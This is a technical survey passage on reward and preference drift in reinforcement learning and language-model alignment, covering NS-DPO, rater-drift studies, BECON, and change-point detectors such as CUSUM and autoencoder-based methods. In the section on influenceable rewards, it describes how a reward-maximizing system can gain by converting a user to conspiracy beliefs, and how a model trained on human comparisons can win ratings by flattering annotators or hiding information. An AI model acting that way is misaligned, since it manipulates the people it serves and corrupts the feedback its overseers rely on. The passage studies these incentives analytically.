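Here γ discounts old data instead of future rewards, and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight about every 14 steps. In the film example, this weighting changes the estimated lead of comedies from 0.37 to −0.55. The estimate now has the right sign but is only about half the size of the true gap, because comparisons from before the change still have 21% of the weight.

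Son and colleagues bound how much reward the trained policy loses at step $T$ compared with the best policy. With $n$ comparisons, $d$ features and a total drift of at most $B_T$, the loss is at most of order $d\sqrt{B_T}/n^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, apart from a normalizing term. It also assumes that the reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space and that every time step supplies a similar number of comparisons. The learner must know $B_T$, because the theorem sets γ to $1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$.

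If preferences drift at a constant rate δ, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and this short form of the bound increases with more data. The longer formula in the theorem is more useful because it levels off at about $(d\delta)^{1/4}$ when drift is slow. This is still weaker than the cube-root rates in earlier sections. One reason is that the theorem's choice of γ makes the learner discard data quickly. With $d = 1$ and δ = 0.001, the learner's memory, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is about 32 steps. Balancing the formula's two error terms would give about 100 steps and restore the cube-root rate, provided the formula also holds for other values of γ.

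Son and colleagues measured how often a trained policy ranked two responses the way current preferences do. Guessing would score 50%. Their first test was a small synthetic problem with 100 time steps, in which the true preferences changed gradually between steps 34 and 66. NS-DPO scored above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window did about as well if it covered the last 33 steps, but it needed more training and was more sensitive to the window length.

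They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with simulated drift:

- **Opinion surveys.** Answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while ordinary DPO scored around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt did not noticeably help DPO.
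- **A sudden change of judge.** One reward model labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the change came late and reversed most labels, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points. Without drift, it matched DPO.
- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels first rewarded helpful responses and later safe ones. Under gradual change, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points. (The printed formula for this change has the two weights the wrong way round, presumably a misprint.)

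These tests were easier than tests with continuing drift would be. In the gradual experiments, preferences stopped changing about two-thirds of the way through, so the last third of the data already matched the test. For sudden changes in the third dataset, Son and colleagues also set γ using the time of the change, which a real learner would not know.

### Has the answer improved, or has the judge changed?

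Evidence about drift in real people's judgements is less clear. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, every researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea based on a recent paper in their field. As a control, the human-written idea was the same both times, so a change in its rating could not come from a change in the idea. The researchers didn't know it would return.

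Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas from the same pool of 100 candidates per researcher. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's change on that idea, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the old ones.

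The data are too noisy to support their conclusion that the gain was transient. The 95% confidence interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so standards may not have shifted at all. The interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes gains larger than the uncorrected one. The two waves also shared almost half their AI-generated ideas on average. Without the shared ideas, the gain was 0.57 before the correction and 0.12 after it, again not clearly different from zero. With this much noise, a study would need about 200 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.44.

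Much of the variation was probably noise in individual ratings. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one researcher's rating of an idea must change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeds measurement error. Averaging over many raters reduces this noise but not a shared change in standards.

Even a shared change may not affect comparisons, which stay the same if researchers become equally more generous to every idea. The study found no significant change in the weight researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity, which fits a change in generosity better than a change in values. Asking the researchers to compare old and new AI ideas side by side in the second wave would have tested the improvement more directly.

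### Inferring preferences from recent history

NS-DPO needs dated comparisons, but a deployed agent may have only an outdated statement of what its user wants. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) addresses this problem with a method of the same name for agents with several objectives, such as speed and low energy use. At each step, the user has hidden weights on the objectives, which sum to one, and a hidden budget, the highest acceptable cost for that step. The agent receives a report of both, but the report may be noisy or late.

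BECON also uses a neural network to estimate the weights and the budget from the last $L$ steps of the agent's history. It then averages these estimates with the reported values, giving the estimates less influence when the network is uncertain. The averaged weights determine how the agent trades off its objectives, and the averaged budget determines when it incurs a penalty for excessive cost.

Choosing $L$ involves the same trade-off as choosing a window. Bui and Huynh assume that if the weights were fixed, the expected error of the estimate would be at most $A/\sqrt{L}$, where $A$ depends on how informative the history is. In their drift model, the weights move a fraction ρ of the way towards a random target at each step. Two sets of weights can be at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the weights move by at most $\sqrt{2}\rho$ per step. The data in the history are $(L+1)/2$ steps old on average,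 which gives

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \frac{A}{\sqrt{L}} + \frac{L+1}{2}\,\sqrt{2}\,\rho.$$

The first term is the statistical error and the second is the staleness error. With $A = 1$ and ρ = 0.001, the best history length is about 79 steps, which gives a statistical error of 0.11 and a staleness error of 0.06. At the best length, the error again grows as the cube root of the drift rate. The bound for the budget has the same form.

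The assumption behind the first term is doubtful in BECON's own setting. The history contains states, actions, the reward for each objective, costs, and the reported weights and budgets. The rewards and costs depend on what the agent does, not on what the user wants, so only the reports contain information about the user. The network can smooth out noise in the reports, but it cannot correct them if they have always understated how much the user cares about safety. Bui and Huynh acknowledge that a finite history may not be enough to identify the hidden preferences.

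BECON had the highest return on all eight simulated control tasks, in which weights and budgets drifted. On the humanoid robot task it scored 4.45, compared with 3.37 for the best of three other methods. On the building energy task, the scores were 7.08 and 7.03. BECON never exceeded the budget, and the other methods exceeded it in at most 0.24% of steps.

BECON also outperformed competing methods when preferences were fixed, so the comparisons with them don't isolate the benefit of inferring drift. On the humanoid task, its lead was 49% without drift and 32% with drift, although the two tests used different measures.

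### Unreliable judges and changing ones

Judgements can also differ from the true objective because the judges are unreliable. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives comparisons from $M$ sources, such as human annotators and reward models. In each of $K$ episodes, every source compares the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's behaviour in episode $k$ with probability $p_k^*$, whereas source $m$ prefers it with probability $p_k^m$. Each source has a deviation budget ω:

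$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k^m - p_k^*| \le \omega.$$

Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve a better order in $K$, $M$ and $\omega$. For example, with $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, $M = 4$ sources and $\omega = 50$, both terms are 50, ignoring constants. Using 100 sources would reduce the first term to 10 but leave the second at 50, because all the sources may err in the same direction. Shi and colleagues also construct a case where a learner that pools the labels and treats them as unbiased has regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$ (or $K$, if that is smaller), which is 5,000 in this example.

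A deviation budget adds up a source's distance from a fixed ideal in every episode, whereas a variation budget counts only how much the source changes between episodes. Suppose a source initially agrees with the ideal judge. Its probability of preferring the learner's behaviour then falls by 0.001 per episode for 100 episodes and stays there, while the ideal probability remains constant. The source's probability has moved by only 0.1, but after 10,000 episodes the accumulated deviation is about 995. If a source keeps drifting away, or an expert's accuracy keeps falling, the accumulated deviation soon exceeds any fixed budget.

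The two approaches also differ in what the learner should aim for. Shi and colleagues treat any departure from the fixed ideal as an error, while Son and colleagues treat the latest preferences as correct. If a user starts choosing documentaries over comedies, the new labels fit either approach. The learner needs some other basis for deciding whether the user has changed her mind or become a worse judge of what she wants.

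### Which preferences should count?

This decision is harder when the system itself can change what people want. In Tomašev and colleagues' model of social norms, the strength of the assistant's influence was fixed. A system that plans ahead to maximize reward may instead select actions that influence its user because doing so increases that reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward MDP. It adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. Each θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action can change θ as well as the state of the world, according to the transition probabilities

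$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The first section suggested including the cause of drift in the state. Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle which θ to use when evaluating an outcome.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob holds at the time of each exposure will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead.

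Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. It resembles the benchmark for dynamic regret, but most of the regret bounds in earlier sections assume that the learner cannot affect the reward function. A learner that can affect it can raise its total reward by making people easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues prove that such incentives are common, at least in deterministic problems with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change, as the changed person rates it, is higher than the best average available without the change, every optimal policy will cause the change once the planning horizon is long enough.

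A shorter horizon can remove this incentive but create others. For example, clickbait gets a high rating immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | It can pay to change what the person wants |
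| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early views or make the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence on θ allowed | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
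| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Clickbait can still pay, and the system cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Only inaction may be acceptable |

Final reward has some appeal because people often understand their choices better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual training of language models on human comparisons resembles this objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering the annotators or hiding information from them.

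A system that maximizes people's initial reward can still have an incentive to influence them, even though later changes in their preferences don't affect the total. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every later step at −10.

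According to Son and colleagues, NS-DPO combines two of these objectives. It favours the preferences people have at training time, then applies them to later users whose preferences may have changed.

ParetoUD takes a different approach. It first rules out any policy that some reachable reward function rates below inaction. Writing $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy π according to $R_\theta$, the condition is

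$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\text{inaction}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

Among the remaining policies, it picks one that no other beats for one θ without doing worse for another. This allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because the original Bob objects to any exposure. The test also requires designers to predict every cognitive state a person could reach and what would happen if the system did nothing.

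Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. They also argue that mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right one, because the same structure can describe both welcome and unwelcome influence. If the system introduced Bob to exercise classes that he dreaded at first and later loved, the numbers in the example could stay the same, but many people would approve.

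In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the idea that a system should satisfy the preferences people hold at some chosen time. They argue that people have several layers of preferences at once, from immediate wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values. This helps explain another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later orders fast food. She may crave fast food while still being committed to her health, so the conflict need not be between her past and present preferences. But the layers don't determine which preference the assistant should follow.

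Kanwal and Tran also argue that people form preferences partly through interaction, including when someone asks about them. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear its survival rate than if they hear the equivalent death rate. If they are right, a system that asks for preferences may influence them by asking. This is also a problem for controls like the one in the Duke study, because rating an idea once may change how a person rates it the next time.

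They propose instead to regulate how preferences change. Changes should be coherent, well informed and free from manipulation. People should endorse them on reflection and end up more able to direct their own lives. By this standard, Bob's conversion is wrong if the system caused it with false claims, even if he is satisfied afterwards, while the exercise classes might be acceptable. Applying the standard requires knowing how a change came about, which Bob's ratings don't record.

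Designers would still have to decide what counts as manipulation and whose reflection matters. After his conversion, Bob might think carefully about his new beliefs and sincerely endorse them.

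## How can reconstruction error reveal that a reward has drifted?

A system has to notice that a person's preferences have changed before it can choose which version to follow. One way is to fit a model to the learner's data and check how well it reproduces new data. The gap between the new data and the model's output is the reconstruction error. Strictly, the term applies to models that compress and rebuild an input, but here it also covers errors in predicting the next state or the reward. If the error rises well above its usual level, something about the data has probably changed.

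### From an error to an alarm

Most detectors of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

1. Fit a model to reference data from a period when the learner performed well.
2. Record the model's normal error on other data from that period.
3. Compute the model's error on each new observation.
4. Add up the amounts by which the errors exceed their normal level.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

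The second step needs separate data because a model usually has smaller errors on the data it learned from. The fourth step deals with noise. If a user finishes 90% of the films a service recommends, one abandoned film means little, but five in a row would happen by chance in only one of every 100,000 sequences of five.

A common way to accumulate the excess is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic, which dates from 1954. Let $x_t$ be the error in round $t$ minus its normal mean, and let σ be its normal standard deviation. With an allowance κ and a threshold $h$,

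$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + x_t - \kappa), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

and the alarm sounds when $W_t > h$. While nothing has changed, the allowance pulls the sum down on average. The maximum keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm.

For example, let κ = 0.5σ and $h$ = 5σ. If the mean error jumps by 1σ, the sum grows by 0.5σ a round and reaches the threshold in about 10 rounds. If the mean error rises by 0.01σ every round, it doesn't exceed the allowance until after round 50. The excess adds up as 0.01σ × (1 + 2 + 3 + …), which passes 5σ at round 82, when the mean error has risen by 0.82σ. These figures ignore noise, which tends to make the alarm for the slow rise come earlier, because a random run of large errors can push the sum over the threshold.

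Such runs also cause false alarms. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the expected time to the first alarm when nothing ever changes. With Gaussian noise and the settings above, that time is about 940 rounds by a standard approximation, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.001.

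If the learner knows the distribution of its data before the change, $p_0$, and after it, $p_1$, it can replace $x_t - \kappa$ with the log-likelihood ratio $\log[p_1/p_0]$ of each observation. For a Gaussian error whose mean jumps by 1σ, this ratio is $(x_t - 0.5\sigma)/\sigma$, so the example above is a rescaled version of the same test. Alegre and colleagues cite two classical results about it. A threshold of $|\log\alpha|$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. And when α is small, the worst expected delay is about

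$$\frac{|\log\alpha|}{D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)},$$

which is asymptotically the shortest possible. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. It is 0.5 in the example, and 5/0.5 gives the same 10 rounds.

The formula shows why small changes take so long to detect. With α = 0.001, a drop in a film genre's completion rate from 0.6 to 0.3 takes about 38 viewings to detect, while a drop from 0.6 to 0.5, one-third the size, takes about 340, or nine times as long. Gradual drift is slow to detect at first because it begins with small changes.

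The Page–Hinkley test is similar but doesn't need a known normal level. It compares each observation $y_t$ with the running mean $\bar{y}_t$ of all observations so far:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + y_t - \bar{y}_t - \kappa).$$

To detect a fall instead of a rise, the test reverses the signs of $y_t$ and $\bar{y}_t$. Drift also moves the running mean, which delays the alarm. If 100 steady rounds come before the slow rise in the example, the alarm comes at about round 100 of the rise instead of round 82.

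### Inputs, next states and rewards

What an alarm means depends on what the model reproduces.

| Model | What it reproduces | Example for the film service | Main cause of a higher error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | The input | The hour and the last film watched | Unfamiliar inputs |
| World model | The next state | Whether the user keeps watching | Changed dynamics |
| Reward predictor | The reward | Whether the user finishes the film | Reward drift |

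An autoencoder compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. To do this well, it has to learn which combinations of values usually occur together. *Unsupervised Unlearning of Concept Drift with Autoencoders* (2022) uses an autoencoder to model only the distribution of the inputs, so a change in tastes affects the reconstruction error only if it also changes the inputs.

A reward predictor's error measures reward drift more directly. Suppose the predictor learned the average reward of each action in each situation during the reference period and has stayed fixed since. Its average error for a given action and situation then equals how far that average reward has drifted. If the reward changes by δ every round, the average error rises steadily, as in the CUSUM example.

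A reward predictor can also distinguish reward drift from a change in the mix of situations. For example, if comedies do better during school holidays because more children are watching, a service that knows who is watching will predict the higher rewards, so its error stays the same.

### Finding the model that predicts best

If old conditions can return, a learner can keep a separate model for each set of conditions, or context, and use whichever predicts best. The film service might keep one model for term time and another for school holidays. When the holiday model starts to predict better, the service can switch to the policy that worked last holiday without learning it again.

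da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, introduced an early method of this kind, RL-CD. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) explains that RL-CD computes an error score for every known context at each decision and activates the context with the lowest score. If every score is above a threshold, RL-CD creates a new context.

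The method in *Implicit Context-aware Learning and Discovery for Streaming Data Analytics* (2019) trains one autoencoder per context and records its normal reconstruction error. When classification accuracy falls sharply, the method compares the autoencoders' errors. If one error is in its normal range, the method assumes that autoencoder's context has returned. If all the errors are too high, it assumes the context is new.

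A threshold on an error score doesn't directly limit the rate of false alarms, so later methods added formal tests for change. Alegre and colleagues' method, MBCD, learns a model of the next state and reward for each context. It uses a multivariate version of CUSUM to decide when the context has changed, then reuses an old policy or starts a new one. Unlike many earlier methods, it doesn't need to train on sample contexts before deployment or know how many contexts there are. Alegre and colleagues claim that the test keeps CUSUM's guarantees, but those guarantees assume that the distributions before and after the change are known, and MBCD has to learn both from data.

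*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) looks for changes in the learner's record of states, actions and rewards. Its method, Context Q-learning, earned more reward than RL-CD in simulations, but it would need to be modified to work when the order of the contexts is unknown.

MBCD predicts next states and rewards jointly, so its alarm does not show which of them has changed. A learner would have to check the two errors separately. Contexts also only approximate gradual drift. If the completion rate for comedies slides from 0.9 to 0.1 over a year, five contexts with rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would keep the error within 0.1. But the learner would have to discover each context from data that keep changing, and could reuse earlier contexts only if tastes returned to what they had been.

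### Using the error to guide exploration

A learner can also use prediction errors without ever raising an alarm. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, add them to the reward, so that the agent has an incentive to visit places where its predictions fail. If $r$ is the actual reward, $\hat{r}$ the predicted reward and $s$ the error in predicting the next observation, the agent maximizes

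$$\alpha s + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(\hat{r} - r)^2 + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,r,$$

where α and β are the weights on the two errors. A known problem with such bonuses is that an agent may keep watching something random, such as television static, because it can never predict it. To reduce this problem, Steinparz and colleagues predict only encoded features of the observation. They train the encoder partly to identify which action the agent took, which encourages it to ignore random details.

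The main tests used Jelly Bean World, a simulated grid where the agent collects items. Green items initially earned +1 and red items −1, and the two rewards then swapped repeatedly over 2 million steps. The swaps were either abrupt or gradual, at intervals of 100,000 or 1 million steps. In the gradual versions, each reward moved by 2 over the interval, so it drifted by 0.00002 or 0.000002 per step.

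Steinparz and colleagues first compared two widely used learning algorithms without the bonus. PPO, which learns from its latest actions, adapted well to gradual swaps over a million steps. It did worse when the swaps were abrupt, and worst when they were abrupt and frequent. DQN, which learns from a large store of past experience, failed in all four versions. By default, DQN explores less as training goes on, and after a swap its store still contains the old rewards. DQN recovered when they shrank the store and restarted exploration at each abrupt swap, but they had to supply the times of the swaps, which a detector is supposed to provide.

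The reward model's error reflected the changes in reward, and Steinparz and colleagues conclude that the error detects these changes accurately. They support this with a plot of the error over time rather than a threshold, a detection delay or a false-alarm rate. The task also makes detection easy, since each item has a fixed reward without noise.

The reward model keeps learning, so its error depends on how fast the reward is moving rather than how far it has moved in total. Suppose the model corrects 1% of its error at each step. An abrupt swap produces an error of 2 immediately, but under the slowest gradual drift, 0.000002 per step, the error would settle at 0.000002/0.01, or 0.0002. A second copy of the model that stops learning would reveal the total movement.

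Steinparz and colleagues' clearest evidence that the bonus helps comes from an experiment that changed what the agent sees. When the colours of the items and the background changed, PPO failed without the bonus and recovered with it. They set β to zero, so errors in predicting the reward did not affect the agent.

### Using an alarm to change how the agent learns

de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, use an alarm to restart exploration automatically. Their method, MORPHIN, is a version of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated values $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. MORPHIN applies the Page–Hinkley test to the total reward of each episode. When the test detects a change, the agent goes back to choosing actions at random and then gradually reduces this exploration. It keeps its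 table, so it doesn't have to learn everything again.

The step size of its updates depends on a separate error, the temporal-difference error:

$$e = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

This is the gap between the old estimate $Q(s,a)$ and a new one based on the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The step size is

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\min} + \frac{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}}{1 + e^{-(|e| - k)}},$$

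where the $e$ at the base of the exponential is the usual constant 2.718. With $k = 5$, as in the experiments, the step size is halfway between its limits when the error is 5.

In the main test, an agent started at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and had to reach a goal worth 100. The goal moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. After the first move, MORPHIN took 136 episodes on average to settle on a good path, compared with 256 for ordinary Q-learning. After the next two moves, MORPHIN took 175 and 168 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning failed to settle before the goal moved again. Over 1,500 episodes, MORPHIN needed about 23,300 steps in total and Q-learning about 40,700.

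The comparison favours MORPHIN because the ordinary learner explored less and less and never restarted. A learner that restarted on a fixed schedule would have been a stronger baseline. The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the alarm and how much from the variable step size.

In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic and recovered quickly, but missed a later decrease. De la Rosa and colleagues tuned its settings by hand for each task.

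A change of goal can cause errors of up to about 100, which raises the step size close to its maximum. Gradual drift has much less effect. If a reward has moved by 0.1 since the last update, MORPHIN raises the step size by less than 0.1% of its range. Random rewards can also produce large errors, and MORPHIN then takes larger steps, although by the tracking formula in the second section, steps should get smaller as noise increases.

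### Detecting changes in what an agent sees

A world model predicts what an agent will observe after each action. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) tests two detectors based on DreamerV2, which learns a world model from images and uses it to train a policy.

The simpler detector, PP-MARE, makes two reconstructions of the current image. One uses only the model's prediction from the past, and the other also uses the real image. The detector raises an alarm if the average difference between their pixels exceeds a threshold that a person has to tune.

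The other detector, the KL bound, avoids this tuning. DreamerV2 represents the current state by a probability distribution over a set of hidden variables. It normally computes this distribution from both the history and the current image. The detector also computes it from the history alone, from the image alone and from neither, then measures the KL divergence of the full distribution from each of these. It treats the observation as normal if

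$$D_{\text{history}} \;\le\; D_{\text{neither}} - D_{\text{image}}.$$

For example, if the divergence is 10 with neither the image nor the history and 2 with the image alone, the alarm sounds when the divergence with the history alone exceeds 8. In a familiar environment, the history predicts the current state well, so this last divergence is small. After an unexpected change, the prediction fails and the divergence rises.

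Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in standard video games, a small maze and simulated robot tasks. They then changed each environment, with changes such as invisible cars, an extra-difficult game level or different friction, and ran the agents for 300 episodes without further training. They compared their detectors with RIQN, which applies CUSUM to the prediction errors of several models.

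The table gives the average delay in steps for four of the changes.

| Change | KL bound | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway game: invisible cars | 0.01 or less | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Boxing game: one arm disabled | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| Cart and pole: small perturbation | 51.9 | 45.4 | 6.2 |
| Four-legged robot: low damping | 89.8 | 49.1 | 94.3 |

The KL bound had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate averaged 31% in the video games and 28% in the robot tasks, and it reached 68% in the cart-and-pole task, where RIQN detected changes fastest. A detector that often raises false alarms will also detect real changes sooner, so detection delays can be compared fairly only at similar false-positive rates.

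These detectors look for sudden, permanent changes in images and dynamics. The KL bound checks each step separately, whereas CUSUM accumulates small excesses. DreamerV2 also predicts rewards, but neither detector uses those predictions. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid methods that wait for rewards to fall, because rewards may be rare and a fall may come too late to prevent harm. Their argument applies to changes that are visible before they affect the reward. When only the reward function changes, the reward may be the earliest evidence.

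One experiment comes closer to testing a change in the objective. Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in a small maze and counted a detection as correct if it involved the fake goal. The KL bound was only 49% accurate, because it often flagged the back of a door, which the agent had rarely seen in training. After they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%. The reference data therefore need to cover the situations the agent will meet, not just those its trained policy usually visits.

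### Detecting changes in a stream of inputs

Autoencoders need neither rewards nor labels. OWADD, the detector in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026), trains a small autoencoder on the first 200 examples of a data stream, then stores 1,000 reconstruction errors as a reference. For each new chunk of 200 examples, it performs 15 statistical tests, each comparing 30 random errors from the reference with 30 from the chunk. It reports drift if more than 30% of the tests (at least 5 of the 15) find that the new errors are significantly larger.

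At a 5% significance level, an average of 0.75 of the 15 tests would be positive without drift. If the tests were independent, a chunk would have about a 0.06% chance of causing a false alarm. The real chance is probably higher, because the tests use the same errors and one unusual chunk can affect many of them.

After an alarm, OWADD trains the autoencoder on the current chunk and empties its reference store. It cannot detect drift again until five more chunks have refilled the store.

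Komorniczak compared OWADD with six other detectors that use no labels, on synthetic streams of 40,000 examples with 50 features each. The drift experiment covered 180 configurations, each run ten times. The changes were sudden shifts in the known classes or the appearance of new ones. OWADD ranked first for matching the number of alarms to the number of changes, although its lead over the next detector was not statistically significant. It ranked second for the distance from each alarm to the nearest change, and third for the distance from each change to the nearest alarm.

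The results depended heavily on how well separated the classes were. In streams with three new classes, the average distance from a change to the nearest alarm was about 3.5 chunks when the classes were well separated and about 12 chunks when they overlapped. Komorniczak leaves gradual change to future work.

Other autoencoder detectors differ mainly in how they compare errors. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes AECDD, which uses a Kolmogorov test to compare the distributions of old and new errors. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) describes ADD, which compares the errors on each batch with those on the previous batch. A fixed reference like OWADD's has an advantage when drift is slow, because the difference from it can keep growing while neighbouring batches look alike.

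### Testing the rewards directly

A learner that observes its rewards can test them for drift without a predictive model. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) studies how soon an observer can tell that the rewards of a trained agent with a fixed policy have fallen.

Comparing average rewards before and after a possible drift wastes information when some parts of an episode are much noisier than others. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with variances of 1 and 100, and both fall by 1. Their sum falls by 2 and has a standard deviation of about 10, so the fall is about 0.2 standard deviations. If the test instead gives the second reward a weight of 0.01, the weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so the fall is about one standard deviation. The unweighted test would need about 25 times as many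 episodes to provide the same evidence.

Greenberg and Mannor extend this to rewards that are correlated with each other. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards $X$ in normal operation, their statistic is

$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A low value of $s$ indicates deterioration. They prove that the test has the greatest possible power when the rewards are Gaussian and all fall by the same amount. A second version looks for a fall in only part of the episode.

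Greenberg and Mannor set the alarm threshold using artificial records, which they build by drawing whole episodes at random from the reference data. They run the test on many such records and choose the threshold so that only 5% cause an alarm. Each record covers 30 or 50 episodes, so this amounts to about one false alarm in every 600 to 1,000 episodes. The usual formulas for false alarms don't apply because they assume independent observations, and rewards in one of the simulated tasks stayed correlated for hundreds of steps.

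The experiments used a pendulum, a running robot and a walking humanoid, with 100 runs for each kind of change. In some runs the penalty for using force increased, which is true reward drift. The proposed tests detected the higher penalty in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on the simple average missed it in the pendulum task even when the penalty had tripled. CUSUM and a standard multivariate test also did poorly.

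They also changed the dynamics, for example by making the pendulum longer. The total reward then fell, but rewards rose slightly in the least noisy parts of the episode. Their statistic gives those parts the most weight, so it often missed the fall. Running several tests in parallel gave reasonable results in every scenario. The method also needs reference data from the fixed policy, although 300 episodes were enough for reasonable results on the running robot.

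A direct test on rewards makes few assumptions, but it can't show why the rewards fell. The cause could be a new reward function, different dynamics or harder situations. A reward predictor helps separate these causes and can also reduce noise. If the situation and action explain three-quarters of the variance in rewards, subtracting the prediction halves the standard deviation. For Gaussian noise, the delay formula then gives a quarter of the detection delay for the same change in reward. These benefits depend on accurate predictions, and a poor predictor could add its own errors.

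The two approaches can also work together. Greenberg and Mannor point out that their test applies to any episodic signal, so a learner could apply it to a reward predictor's errors instead of the rewards. The learner would then be testing for reward drift itself, while still allowing for noise that varies and persists within an episode.

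## Which drifts does reconstruction error miss?

A detector that never receives the reward cannot detect a change that affects only the reward. Suppose a world model $f$ predicts the next state $s'$ from the state $s$ and action $a$, so its error is $\|f(s,a) - s'\|^2$. The policy and the transition probabilities determine how often each combination of $s$, $a$ and $s'$ occurs, and neither depends on the current reward. As long as both stay the same, the error has the same distribution under every reward function, so more data or a more sensitive test doesn't help. The same argument applies to an autoencoder, which receives only the inputs.

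### Missed changes and harmless alarms

In the table, a film service always shows comedies and monitors an autoencoder that has learned when its users usually watch.

| | Usual hour | Comedies finished | Documentaries finished | Autoencoder's error | Loss per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 9 p.m. | 0.9 | 0.1 | Normal | 0 |
| If tastes change | 9 p.m. | 0.1 | 0.9 | Normal | 0.8 |
| If hours change | 6 a.m. | 0.9 | 0.1 | High | 0 |

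When tastes change, the service loses 0.8 per film without getting an alarm. It does get one when the hours change, although comedies are still the best choice.

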